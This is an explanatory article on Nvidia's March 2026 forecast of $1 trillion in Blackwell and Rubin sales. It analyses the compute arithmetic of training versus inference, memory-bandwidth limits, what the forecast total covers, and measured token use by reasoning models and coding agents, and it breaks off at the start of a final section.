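# The "era of inference" argument behind Nvidia's $1 trillion forecast

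## Training, inference and Nvidia's data-centre chips

Nvidia is the largest seller of the processors that companies use to build and run artificial intelligence. On 16 March 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, forecast at least $1 trillion in sales of two generations of its products, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, through 2027. Huang argued that AI had entered an era of inference, in which computing was shifting from training models to running them, and that running them would take far more computing. Whether he is right depends partly on how much computation training and inference each need, and on which part of a chip each uses most heavily.

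### Tokens, parameters and training

A large language model is a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Software then picks one. The model processes and produces text or other data in units called tokens. A token is often a piece of a word. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues converted 16.2 billion words into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

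The model's parameters, also called weights, determine what the function computes. They are the numbers by which the model multiplies its input at each stage. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 is a convenient example because Meta published its dimensions. Both models are transformers, as are nearly all large language models. A transformer is a stack of similar layers, each with two main parts. The attention part adds information from earlier tokens to each token. The feed-forward part processes each token separately and usually holds most of the parameters.

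Training is the computation that sets the model's parameters. It begins with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of text while an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, hold a conversation or work through problems. Some post-training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make good answers more likely. This requires running the model a great deal during training, which makes it harder to count training and inference chips separately.

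Inference is running a trained model to produce output. The model's parameters stay fixed, however many people use it. Nvidia uses the word broadly, and the letter to shareholders in its *Annual Review* (2026) lists responses, reasoning and actions among what inference generates.

### Counting the operations

The standard estimates for both activities go back to Kaplan and colleagues. To process one token, a model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. A model with N parameters therefore performs about 2N operations per token. This is the forward pass, from input to output, and inference needs nothing else. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one because, as *CWM* (2025), a paper on an open model for writing code, explains, it has to compute gradients for the parameters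 and also for the inputs to each layer. The total comes to 6N operations per training token. For a training set of D tokens:

- Training takes about 6 × N × D operations.
- Inference takes about 2 × N operations per token.

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) gives a figure of roughly 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations for training Llama 3 70B, which learned from about 15 trillion tokens. Running the model takes about 140 billion operations per token, so inference overtakes training, in operations, after about 45 trillion tokens of prompts and answers, three times the training set. The factor of three holds for a model of any size because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token and inference takes about two. A popular model can go far beyond the point where inference overtakes training, though a little-used one will never reach it.

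For a mixture-of-experts model, N in the arithmetic estimate counts only the parameters used for each token. Such a model replaces the single feed-forward network in a layer with several parallel networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. Only 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters are active for any one token, so the estimate is about 26 billion operations per token rather than 93 billion. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that all the experts must still be held in memory, so the memory requirement depends on the total parameter count. The design is now common among large models. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, uses 256 experts, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a successor that keeps the same approach.

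Both estimates also leave out part of the computation for attention. The model compares each token with all the tokens before it, so the computation per token grows with the length of the context, the text the model takes into account. Over a whole text, the computation for these comparisons grows with the square of the length. Kaplan and colleagues dropped this term because it was negligible at their context length of 1,024 tokens. Their formula puts the ratio of the omitted term to the 2N term at roughly the context length divided by twelve times the model's width, which is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. Llama 3 70B has a width of 8,192, so the two terms would be equal at a context of about 100,000 tokens.

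Contexts of that size are no longer unusual. In the keynote that contained the forecast (Nvidia, 2026), Huang described inputs growing from perhaps 100,000 tokens to perhaps millions, and DeepSeek built its V4 models for contexts of a million tokens. For long documents and long-running tasks, the 2N figure is better treated as a minimum, although designers keep looking for forms of attention that need less computation.

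### Prefill, decode and the key-value cache

The time a chip needs depends on memory access as well as the number of operations, because the chip must fetch the parameters from memory before it can multiply anything by them. The balance between fetching and multiplying differs sharply between the two stages of inference.

In the first stage, prefill, the model processes the whole input at once. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the chip can fetch a parameter once and use it 1,000 times. Arithmetic usually limits the speed of this stage, as it does in training. The second stage, decode, produces the output one token at a time. Each new token depends on the one before it, so the steps cannot run in parallel, and for a single user the chip has to fetch every active parameter again for every token. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference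 Hardware*, therefore describe decode as memory bound, meaning that its speed depends on memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that the memory can deliver. Much of the chip's arithmetic capacity stands idle during this stage.

At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3 70B occupies 140 gigabytes. Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, list eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a Blackwell processor, each delivering at most about 1.25 terabytes per second, for a total of about 10 terabytes per second. Reading all the parameters once therefore takes at least 14 milliseconds, so a single user could receive no more than about 70 tokens per second from one processor, even if its arithmetic were infinitely fast. Engineers can raise this limit by storing each parameter in fewer bits or by splitting the model across several processors that read their parts at the same time.

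Operators can also serve many users in one batch. The chip then fetches each parameter once and applies it to the next token of every user in the batch, which uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle. Batching raises throughput, the tokens per second that a system produces for all its users together, but it tends to lower interactivity, the tokens per second that one user receives. Operators have to choose a balance between the two, so a single speed figure for an AI chip means little unless that balance is known.

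Batching also does not reduce the fetching of another large body of data that decode needs, the key-value cache. Every layer computes two sets of numbers for each token: a key, used to calculate how relevant the token is to later ones, and a value, which holds the information passed to them. The software stores these in the cache to avoid recomputing them for the entire text at every step. Prefill builds the cache from the prompt. At each decode step, according to *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), the new token attends to all the cached keys and values, and the model then adds one more entry per layer.

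The cache grows in proportion to the context, and it can become very large. Patel and Singh calculate its size for one user as

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2 bytes.

The first 2 stands for keys and values, the last 2 is the number of bytes per number, and the heads are the parallel units of the model's attention mechanism. By this formula, Llama 3 70B needs about a third of a megabyte per token, or 1.3 gigabytes at a context of 4,096 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes at about 128,000. The caches for four users at the longer context would take up more memory than the model's parameters.

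Unlike the parameters, each user's cache serves only that user, so the chip must read each cache separately. Attention during decode therefore remains bound by memory bandwidth at any batch size, as Patel and Singh stress. Model designers have responded by shrinking the cache. In GPT-3, every attention head keeps its own keys and values, and the cache for a context of 128,000 tokens, far longer than GPT-3 could handle, would take 618 gigabytes. The heads of Llama 3 share keys and values in groups, which accounts for most of the difference in cache size between the two models.

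Ma and Patterson report, however, that the speed of Nvidia's processors at one standard kind of arithmetic rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. They wrote in January 2026 that nobody had yet designed a GPU, or one of Google's competing TPU chips, solely for running language models. The slower growth in bandwidth matters more as outputs lengthen, for instance in reasoning models, which write many intermediate tokens before they answer. It also means that the 3D rule above probably understates how many chips inference needs, because an operation in decode can take up far more of a processor's time than an operation in training.

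### What Nvidia sells

Nvidia's main product is the graphics processing unit (GPU). The company first made GPUs for video games, but their many small cores, which calculate simultaneously, also suit the multiplications inside a neural network. Nvidia also sells central processors (CPUs), which run ordinary software and coordinate the GPUs, and data processing units, which handle network and storage traffic. Its networking products include NVLink, which joins GPUs so closely that they can act almost as one, and InfiniBand and Ethernet equipment, which connects larger groups of machines. Nvidia supplies software with the hardware, most importantly CUDA, the platform developers use to program the GPUs.

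Customers can buy these products as modules, but Nvidia increasingly delivers whole racks, the cabinets that stand in rows in a data centre. Nvidia's data-centre business took in $194 billion of the company's $216 billion in revenue in fiscal 2026, according to the *Annual Review*. Networking brought in more than $31 billion, about a sixth of data-centre revenue.

In March 2026, customers were buying Blackwell, the generation Nvidia launched in 2024 to succeed Hopper. The name covers both a GPU design and the systems built around it. The best-known version is a liquid-cooled rack with 72 Blackwell GPUs and 36 of Nvidia's Grace CPUs. NVLink connects all 72 GPUs, compared with eight in the usual Hopper system. This suits decode well because a large model and its caches can be spread across 72 sets of memory that work in parallel. An improved version, Blackwell Ultra, began shipping between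 late April and late July 2025. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* reports that Blackwell products brought in most of the company's data-centre revenue in fiscal 2026.

Vera Rubin, the next generation, combines the Rubin GPU with the Vera CPU. Its main rack again holds 72 GPUs, with twice the NVLink bandwidth of the Blackwell rack. Nvidia puts the rack's peak speed for four-bit numbers at 3.6 exaflops (3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per second), or 50 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for each GPU. At that speed, and with the bandwidth of the eight memory stacks that Ma and Patterson list for Rubin, a GPU could perform a few thousand operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory. Decoding for one user with four-bit parameters needs only about four operations per byte, so the imbalance between arithmetic and memory remains in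 the new generation.

Nvidia also uses the name Vera Rubin for a wider platform that includes that rack. In its running coverage of the March conference, Nvidia (2026) described the platform as seven chips and five rack-scale systems. One of those systems is a rack of chips for fast decode, based on technology from the start-up Groq. In its annual report, the company expected production shipments of Rubin to begin in the second half of fiscal 2027, and in August 2026 it announced that Vera Rubin was in full production. New designs now arrive about once a year. Rubin Ultra, which links 144 GPUs, is due next, followed by a generation called Feynman.

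### Nvidia's fiscal years

Nvidia's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday in January and is numbered for the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2026 covers almost the same period as calendar 2025. The dates for fiscal 2026 and 2027 follow from Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly filing with the American securities regulator. The dates for fiscal 2028 follow from the last-Sunday rule.

| Fiscal year | First day | Last day | Weeks | Roughly |
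|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 27 January 2025 | 25 January 2026 | 52 | calendar 2025 |
| 2027 | 26 January 2026 | 31 January 2027 | 53 | calendar 2026 |
| 2028 | 1 February 2027 | 30 January 2028 | 52 | calendar 2027 |

A forecast that runs through calendar 2027 reaches almost to the end of fiscal 2028. The second half of fiscal 2027, when Nvidia expected Rubin to start shipping, runs from 27 July 2026 to 31 January 2027. The final quarter of fiscal 2027 has 14 weeks, while the others have 13. At a steady weekly rate, the extra week alone would raise that quarter's sales by nearly 8 per cent.

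## Huang's argument and what the $1 trillion counts

Huang gave the forecast a little over 50 minutes into his keynote at GTC, Nvidia's annual developer conference in San Jose. He had just explained why demand for computing had risen, and he spent most of the next hour arguing that customers should meet that demand with Nvidia's hardware.

### Three stages and a million-fold increase

In Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026) of the speech, Huang attributes the growth in demand to three changes in what AI can do. The first came with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of 2022. Huang said computing had been based on retrieval and was now generative. Looking up a stored file takes little arithmetic, but a language model has to compute every token of its answer.

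The second change came with OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and then o3. Huang said that o1 was only a little larger than the model before it. It used more computation because it processed more tokens, both in the context it took in and in what it wrote while working through a problem. In terms of the 2N estimate, N hardly changed but the number of tokens rose steeply.

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, brought the third. It reads files, writes code, compiles and tests it, and revises what fails. Huang called it the first agentic model and said that every software engineer at Nvidia now worked with one or more such agents. He concluded that the "inflection point of inference" had arrived because AI could now do productive work.

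Huang then said that over two years the computation the work required had grown roughly 10,000-fold and usage had "probably" grown 100-fold. Multiplied together, these give a million-fold increase. He gave no measurement for either factor and presented the product as a belief: "It is the feeling that we all have." He added that start-ups, OpenAI and Anthropic had the same feeling. The transcript has two years, but the running coverage on Nvidia's own blog quotes him as saying that demand had grown a million-fold "over the last few years". A million-fold rise works out to 1,000-fold a year over two years, but only about 32-fold a year over four.

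The multiplication also holds only if the computation needed per use of AI rose 10,000-fold on average. If 1 per cent of tasks came to need 10,000 times as much computation and the rest stayed the same, the average would rise about 100-fold. With 100 times the usage, total demand would then rise about 10,000-fold. Huang did not say whether his factor of 10,000 described a typical request or the most demanding work.

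Huang ended this part of the keynote by linking computation to revenue. If OpenAI and Anthropic could get more capacity, he said, they could generate more tokens, their revenue would rise, more people could use their models and the models could become smarter. Three weeks earlier, on Nvidia's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), he had said more bluntly that "compute equals revenues." This claim is very important to the forecast because it gives customers who are short of chips a reason to keep buying them. But the claim is about revenue, and a customer can only keep buying if the revenue from an extra chip eventually exceeds its cost. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, went further than Huang on that call and described tokens as profitable.

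### The six premises

Huang's argument needs six premises, some of which he stated and some of which he only assumed.

1. Work per task rises. Reasoning models and agents need far more computation for each task than earlier chatbots did.
2. Use rises. More people and companies use AI, and they use it more often.
3. Inference becomes the main load. Running models takes over from training them as the largest use of AI computing.
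4. Cheaper tokens expand demand. Each generation of chips lowers the cost of a token, and customers respond by using so many more tokens that their total spending on chips rises.
5. The demand goes to Nvidia. Customers buy its systems rather than those of its rivals or chips of their own.
6. Buyers can pay and build. They have the money, the electricity, the sites and the parts to install what they want.

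The first two premises concern the quantity of computing, but the forecast is in dollars. Customers' spending on chips equals the number of tokens they use multiplied by the chip cost per token, and Huang devoted much of the keynote to showing how fast that cost was falling. He said that Blackwell had raised throughput 35-fold over Hopper in the price range where providers earn most. He also claimed a 350-fold increase over two years in the rate at which a one-gigawatt data centre produces tokens. If that is right, a customer whose token use grew 350-fold over the same period could meet all of it with the same amount of power. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the fourth premise, and Huang gave little direct support for it beyond a remark that falling computing costs encourage new growth.

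Huang also argued that more efficient hardware could increase spending by letting providers sell better tokens at higher prices, as well as cheaper ones. He sketched a market with a free tier, tiers at $3, $6 and $45 per million tokens, and perhaps one day a premium service at $150. In his example, the owner of a one-gigawatt data centre divides its power equally among free, medium, high and premium tiers. He calculated that the data centre would earn five times as much revenue with Blackwell as with Hopper, and five times as much with Vera Rubin as with Blackwell. He called the example simplistic, and it assumes that buyers exist for everything the expensive tiers can produce.

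Huang's own figures show how large an assumption that is. He imagined a researcher using 50 million tokens a day at $150 per million, which comes to $7,500 a day, and treated the expense as trivial for a research team. Later in the keynote, he proposed giving each Nvidia engineer an annual token budget worth about half of a base salary of a few hundred thousand dollars. A budget of $150,000 would last that researcher 20 days.

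Huang's claim of a new era requires inference to become the main load, but the dollar total depends on this less than one might expect, because Nvidia would sell chips for both training and inference if training kept growing as fast. Nvidia's *2026 Highlights* (2026), a later summary of the conference, still makes the shift central, saying that AI "was defined by training. Now it is defined by inference." The shift matters more for the fifth premise, where it could count against Nvidia. According to Reuters' *Nvidia bets on AI inference as chip revenue opportunity hits $1 trillion* (2026), Nvidia's chips have dominated training but face stronger competition in inference from central processors and from custom chips such as Google's.

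Huang conceded part of this on stage. He said the 72-GPU rack "runs out of steam" if a service has to deliver 1,000 tokens per second to a user rather than 400, because the rack lacks the bandwidth. This is the memory limit on decode, and it is why Nvidia licensed Groq's technology. Otherwise, he argued that Nvidia's systems run every kind of model in any cloud, so buyers can count on keeping them busy for years. He also put the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at about $40 billion before any computers go in. He argued that an owner who has spent that much would lose money by filling the building with chips that produce fewer tokens per watt, even if the chips were free.

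Huang mostly expressed confidence in the sixth premise. During the February call, Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya pointed out that the largest cloud companies were already heading for nearly $700 billion in capital spending in 2026 and that some were generating less spare cash. Huang replied that he was confident their cash flow would grow because agents had made computing directly productive. In the keynote, he added that Nvidia's suppliers could now build thousands of Vera Rubin systems a week.

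Huang spent most of his explanation on agents, but the forecast has other support. He said the top five hyperscalers accounted for 60 per cent of Nvidia's business and used some of the chips for their own search engines and recommendation systems, which they were moving from older methods to large language models. On a call in February, Kress had put the share of the top five at a little over 50 per cent of data-centre revenue. She also said that moving existing workloads to GPUs and improving them with AI would provide roughly half of Nvidia's long-term opportunity. If so, a large part of the demand would remain even if the 10,000-fold figure were badly wrong.

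### Sustained demand and demand beyond the forecast

Huang drew two conclusions that need different evidence. The first is that customers will keep buying Blackwell and Rubin systems through 2027 fast enough to bring the total to $1 trillion. The second is that demand will exceed that forecast. "In fact, we are going to be short," he said right after giving the number, and he was "certain" that demand for computing would be much higher.

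Nvidia's deliveries and purchase orders, which each covered part of the total, support the claim that demand will last. Huang cited scarcity as evidence that demand will exceed the forecast. Spot prices for GPUs were soaring, and cloud companies were charging more even for Ampere, a generation Nvidia had begun shipping about six years earlier. These are good signs that customers wanted more chips in March 2026 than they could get, but weaker evidence about late 2027, because rental prices can fall quickly once supply catches up. Buyers may also order extra chips during a shortage to keep their place in the queue, in which case the order book overstates demand.

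Even if Huang is right about being short and demand exceeds $1 trillion, Nvidia's revenue could stay at or below that figure, because the company might not obtain enough memory or its customers enough electricity. At a press conference on 17 March, he also made the stronger statement that the revenue opportunity was "likely to be larger than $1 trillion" by the end of 2027 (Nellis and Cherney, 2026, *Nvidia sales opportunity for Blackwell, Rubin chips more than $1 trillion*).

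The forecast also had a practical purpose. Huang told CNBC the day after the keynote that the number was a baseline, and that the companies around Nvidia needed to know where it was heading so they could prepare to support a trillion dollars' worth of Blackwell and Rubin. Suppliers who believe the forecast build factories, which makes it easier to reach. Huang therefore had a reason to publish a figure large enough to persuade them, although promising investors too much would hurt Nvidia later.

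### What the figure covers

Huang told his audience that he had seen about $500 billion of demand "last year at this time". He had announced that figure in October 2025 at GTC in Washington, an event he mentioned a few sentences later. At the end of that month, S&P Global (2025) described the figure as cumulative demand for Blackwell and Rubin. Less than five months separated the two forecasts, so Nvidia had revised its outlook faster than his wording implied.

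Kress defined the earlier figure most clearly on Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) in November, as Blackwell and Rubin revenue from the start of 2025 to the end of calendar 2026. When the Morgan Stanley analyst Joseph Moore asked whether $150 billion of it had already shipped, leaving $350 billion, she confirmed it and added that "the number will grow". The $150 billion does not quite fit her definition, because Nvidia's entire data-centre revenue in the first three quarters of fiscal 2026 was about $132 billion. The amount shipped may include Blackwell systems that customers received in late 2024. This uncertainty about the starting point amounts to perhaps $20 billion, which is small compared with $1 trillion.

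By February, Kress expected 2026 sales to exceed the amount included in the $500 billion forecast, and she said Nvidia had secured supply for shipments into 2027. The old forecast was therefore already out of date when Huang compared it with the new one.

The $1 trillion forecast starts in 2025, like the earlier $500 billion forecast, and runs a year longer. Oreskovic (2026), in *The day tech stood still to watch the Jensen Huang show*, noticed that both totals on Huang's chart began in 2025, so he was announcing an additional $500 billion, not $1 trillion. Nvidia's blog also gives the period as 2025 through 2027. Nvidia had already booked the first year's sales by the time of the keynote, and nearly all of its $194 billion in data-centre revenue for fiscal 2026 could count towards the total. That would leave about $800 billion for fiscal 2027 and 2028, or $400 billion a year, more than twice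 the fiscal 2026 figure.

Huang told analysts that the rest consisted of purchase orders and forecast demand, but Nvidia did not say how much belonged to each. A purchase order commits a customer to some degree, while forecast demand is Nvidia's estimate of orders not yet placed. Moore wrote after the keynote that investors should treat a chip company's view of demand 24 months ahead with "a healthy dose of skepticism". He still found the long view plausible in this case, because shortages of land and power were forcing Nvidia's customers to commit that far ahead. Sherwood News' *Nvidia keeps giving Wall Street everything it wants* (2026) includes his comments in a collection of analysts' reactions.

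The $1 trillion total covers only some of what Nvidia sells to data centres. At the analyst session on 17 March, Huang said he had counted only Blackwell and Rubin so that the number would be comparable with the previous one. He excluded Rubin Ultra, Feynman, Groq systems and Vera processors sold on their own, according to his remarks as published by the technology research firm Constellation Research. Morningstar's investor note *Nvidia* also lists storage racks and the older Hopper generation among the exclusions.

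| Product | In the $1 trillion? | Timing or size |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell and Rubin systems | Yes | 2025 to 2027 |
| Networking and CPUs sold with them | Probably | Accounts differ |
| Hopper | No | Sales mostly in 2025 |
| Groq systems | No | Shipments from about the third quarter of 2026 |
| Stand-alone Vera CPUs | No | "Multi-billion dollar business", according to Huang |
| Storage racks | No | New in 2026 |
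| Rubin Ultra | No | Probably the second half of 2027 |
| Feynman | No | 2028 |

Reports conflict on whether the $1 trillion includes networking equipment. Nellis and Cherney reported from the press conference that the estimate leaves out Nvidia's networking chips. Sherwood News, relying on analysts, reported that Nvidia had clarified that the total includes the networking equipment and CPUs associated with Blackwell and Rubin. The November call supports the second account. Discussing progress towards the earlier $500 billion figure, Kress said that Nvidia had shipped $50 billion in the quarter. Data-centre revenue that quarter was $51 billion, including about $2 billion from Hopper and $8.2 billion from networking, so Blackwell without networking would have come to only about $41 billion. Since Huang said he had kept the scope of the earlier figure, the trillion very probably includes networking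 too. If it does not, networking's fiscal 2026 share of data-centre revenue would imply roughly $200 billion of further sales.

Excluding Rubin Ultra is awkward because a customer who chose it over the standard Rubin late in 2027 would raise Nvidia's revenue while lowering the total that Huang had defined. The company could miss $1 trillion on a strict count because its newer product sold well. Feynman does not raise this problem because Nvidia does not expect it before 2028.

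Quartr's *NVIDIA (NVDA) GTC Financial Analyst Q&A summary* (2026) reports that Groq systems, CPUs and storage could increase Nvidia's opportunity by 25 to 50 per cent. That would add $250 billion to $500 billion if it applied to the whole $1 trillion. Nvidia is unlikely to have meant that much by the end of 2027, because Groq systems were not due to ship until the second half of 2026 and Huang put stand-alone CPUs in the billions of dollars. Part of the range seems to be based on his suggestion that customers add Groq hardware to about a quarter of a data centre, which Morningstar expected to happen over time.

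### Why a doubled total looked like slower growth

Nvidia's shares rose by as much as 4.8 per cent on the day of the keynote, then gave up most of the gain. They closed at $183.19, up 1.6 per cent, according to a news report carried by ArcaMax. Sherwood News reported that this was below their price when Huang began to speak. investingLive (2026) suggested that trading algorithms may have mistaken the $1 trillion total for annual revenue. The shares slipped another 0.4 per cent the next morning, according to Roshan (2026) in *Nvidia stock fails to rally after Huang's speech but analysts remain bullish*.

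Constellation Research wrote that Wall Street had taken the projection as weaker-than-expected growth. The longer forecast period explains much of that reaction. The total had doubled, but it covered three years instead of two, so the average rose from $250 billion a year to $333 billion. The growth implied for 2027 depends on how much of the $1 trillion falls in 2026, and Kress had already told investors to expect more in 2026 than the October forecast included.

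The table below works this out, assuming that the total is exactly $1 trillion and that $194 billion of it fell in 2025. The first row keeps the October forecast for 2026. The second starts with Nvidia's guidance of $78 billion in revenue for the first quarter of fiscal 2027 and raises quarterly revenue by $10 billion each quarter after that, about as fast as the company had been growing. Data centres would then bring in about $340 billion if their share of revenue stayed at its latest level. The third row is based on an even stronger 2026.

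| Sales in 2026 | Growth in 2026 | Left for 2027 | Growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $306 billion | 58% | $500 billion | 63% |
| $340 billion | 75% | $466 billion | 37% |
| $400 billion | 106% | $406 billion | about 2% |

An investor who took the February guidance seriously would have assumed the second row, or something between the second and the third. Nvidia's data-centre revenue had grown by 68 per cent in fiscal 2026, so on that assumption growth would fall by about half in 2027, or nearly stop. The same total looks like continued rapid growth to an investor who still uses the October figure for 2026.

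Published estimates put the forecast in line with or above Wall Street's expectations. According to Kumaresan (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says $1 Trillion In Blackwell And Rubin Sales*, JPMorgan calculated that it implied at least $50 billion to $70 billion more data-centre revenue over 2026 and 2027 than Wall Street expected, and Citi found it in line with expectations. Morningstar thought that it pointed to well over $500 billion of data-centre revenue in fiscal 2028, above the consensus, and took the flat share price as a sign that investors doubted the forecast. Investors may instead have believed it but worried about what would follow. The forecast stops at the end of 2027, so it could do little to settle that worry. Harlan Sur of JPMorgan wrote that the debate had moved to how long the cycle of AI spending would last, and Moore thought that the share price already allowed for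 a fall in earnings, though there was no sign of one yet.

Huang's reply to the analysts on 17 March was mainly about what the forecast covered. He said he had "strong confidence and visibility" of more than $1 trillion, and that the number left out much of what Nvidia had begun to sell since the previous year. That is a fair answer to anyone who had taken the figure for a forecast of total revenue, but it does not by itself answer the concern about slower growth in Blackwell and Rubin. On that point, he said in a television interview the same day, which Kumaresan quotes, that the end of 2027 was still 21 months away and that he expected more orders before then. The October forecast gave him some support, since Nvidia had expected to exceed it within four months of announcing it.

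## Computation per task in reasoning models and agents

Huang's first premise is that a task now takes far more computation than it did when most people used AI only to chat. He put the increase at roughly 10,000-fold in two years. Measurements from before and after the keynote also show growth in the work per task, by a factor of anywhere from less than 2 to more than 10,000. The factor depends largely on which tasks one compares and whether one counts text that the model has already processed.

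### Why a reasoning model writes more

A model with N parameters does roughly 2N operations for every token, whether the question is easy or hard. A chatbot that answers a difficult problem in 20 words therefore uses only about 30 tokens' worth of computation to write the answer. Writing out intermediate steps lets it do more computation before it answers. The model can also use those steps as context for later tokens, so it can split a problem into parts, check a result and drop an approach that has failed.

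*The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) traces step-by-step reasoning back to prompts that asked a model to show its work. OpenAI's o1 later learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. The user may see only a short final answer, but the provider has to compute all the reasoning behind it.

The increase is clearest in comparisons of related models. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) found that, in tests of basic mathematics, Microsoft's Phi-4 wrote an average of 379 tokens per answer, while Phi-4-reasoning wrote 6,066, or 16 times as many. The reasoning model was also less accurate, scoring 72 per cent against Phi-4's 79 per cent.

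The number of tokens generated depends as much on the task as on the model. One small open reasoning model in *RFEval* (2026) averaged 13,403 tokens on one of seven tasks and 372 on another. Models also split text into tokens differently, but this explains little of the variation in token counts. When *OckBench* (2025) ran the same outputs through several models' tokenizers, the counts differed by at most 10 per cent.

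The multiple can also be small. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, ran a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with its reasoning mode on and off. Turning it on increased the number of tokens by 75 per cent on problems from the AIME, a difficult school competition, and by 21 per cent on an easier set called MATH-500. With the mode off, the model still wrote about 6,000 tokens per AIME problem, evidently because it was writing out much of its working. Energy per token barely changed between the modes, so energy per problem rose almost in proportion to the number of tokens.

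### What an agent adds

An agent calls the model many times for one task. In each round, which *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) calls a step, the model reads the context and either gives a final answer or requests a tool, for example to open a file or run a test. The agent's software adds the tool's output to the context and calls the model again. The model's parameters do not change between calls, so the context is its only record of what has happened, and every call has to include the instructions, the files, the test results and the model's own earlier writing.

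If each step adds g tokens to the context, an agent that takes K steps therefore reads about g × K²/2 tokens in total, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the reading. A failed attempt uses tokens itself and also lengthens the context for every later call, unless the software removes the attempt from the context.

Some agents hand parts of a task to subagents, each with its own context. If the subagents work independently, total computation grows in proportion to their number, and starting each one with a short context can save some rereading. If every subagent reads what all the others write, the total can grow with the square of their number. *Where Should Agents Live?* (2026) measured the energy used by teams of up to 30 agents and found that it grew at rates between these two, with exponents from 1.02 to 1.42 depending on the model and batch size.

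Checking work can take more tokens than producing the first attempt. *Tokenomics* (2026), which appeared two months before the keynote, tracked token use in 30 software tasks in ChatDev, a system in which agents play roles such as programmer and reviewer. Code review used more tokens than any other stage, and most of the tokens were input.

### A worked example

The figures here are illustrative. A chat reply handles 1,000 tokens, counting the question and the answer. A reasoning model handles 22,000 for a harder question, nearly all of them written while it works. An agent starts from a 1,000-token request and takes 50 steps. It writes 1,000 tokens at each step and gets 1,000 back from its tools, so its context grows from 1,000 tokens to 99,000 and averages 50,000. If the model processes the whole context afresh each time, the total is

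50 × (50,000 + 1,000) = 2,550,000 tokens.

Providers avoid most of that work with prompt caching. They keep the key-value cache between calls, so the model processes only new tokens. The agent then processes the 50,000 tokens it writes and the 50,000 from the user and the tools once each.

| Task | Tokens handled | Multiple of the chat reply |
|---|---|---|
| Chat reply | 1,000 | 1 |
| Reasoning answer | 22,000 | 22 |
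| Agent, earlier context reused | 100,000 | 100 |
| Agent, no caching | 2,550,000 | 2,550 |

Caching matters more as tasks get longer. If the agent took 100 steps, the total without caching would rise to 10.1 million tokens, while the total with caching would only double, to 200,000.

The lower count leaves out some work, because every new token still has to attend to the cached ones. In Llama 3 70B, a new token that follows 50,000 cached ones needs about 130 billion operations for attention, on top of the 140 billion in the 2N estimate. During decode, the chip also has to read about 16 gigabytes of cache for each such token. Averaged over a whole text, attention matches the 2N estimate only at about 100,000 tokens, because early tokens have few others to attend to. Zhu and colleagues report that providers charge about a tenth as much for a cached token as for a fresh one, which gives a rough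 way to weigh this work. At that rate, rereading some 2.4 million tokens costs as much as processing 240,000 new ones, which puts the agent's total at a few hundred times the chat reply's.

### Measured use

When Huang spoke, researchers had published a good deal about reasoning models but less about agents. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (February 2026) covers agents that operate a web browser. These agents took 8 to 12 steps per task on one benchmark and an average of 17 on a harder one, and the great majority of their tokens were input.

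The most direct comparison comes from *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, April 2026), which tested eight models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub. The average problem took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code and 3,500 times as many as a single-turn exercise in reasoning about code. The count includes cached input, which was the largest category in every phase of the work in a detailed analysis of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

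Zhu and colleagues instead collected data on real use from 43 developers who worked with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. The agents read 54.9 billion tokens and wrote 187 million, or about 290 read for each one written. The cache supplied 95.7 per cent of the input. An average request used about 1.4 million tokens, of which only about 60,000 were freshly processed or newly written. The ratio between these two counts is close to the one in the worked example. The developers were using agents for their own research, so use in other workplaces may differ.

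*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports an even higher share of cached input, 99.3 per cent, for Claude Code in a business, and estimates that caching cut the bill by 88.6 per cent. The evidence outside coding is thinner. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, used 7.3 trillion tokens against 1.4 trillion for people, but that most of the agents' tokens came from rereading cached prompts.

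Caching becomes less effective when users pause, because providers discard caches that go unused for a while. *TokTier* (2026) calculates from Zhu and colleagues' data that the cached share of a step was 96 per cent after a pause of less than a minute and 17 per cent after more than an hour. A developer who returns from lunch may therefore pay to process the whole context again.

Even the same task can take very different amounts of computation. Bai and colleagues ran each model four times on each problem. The run that used the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Extra tokens did not reliably improve accuracy, which peaked at intermediate token use. Runs with high token use included more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. Token use also varied between models, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2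 each averaging over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5.

### Testing the factor of 10,000

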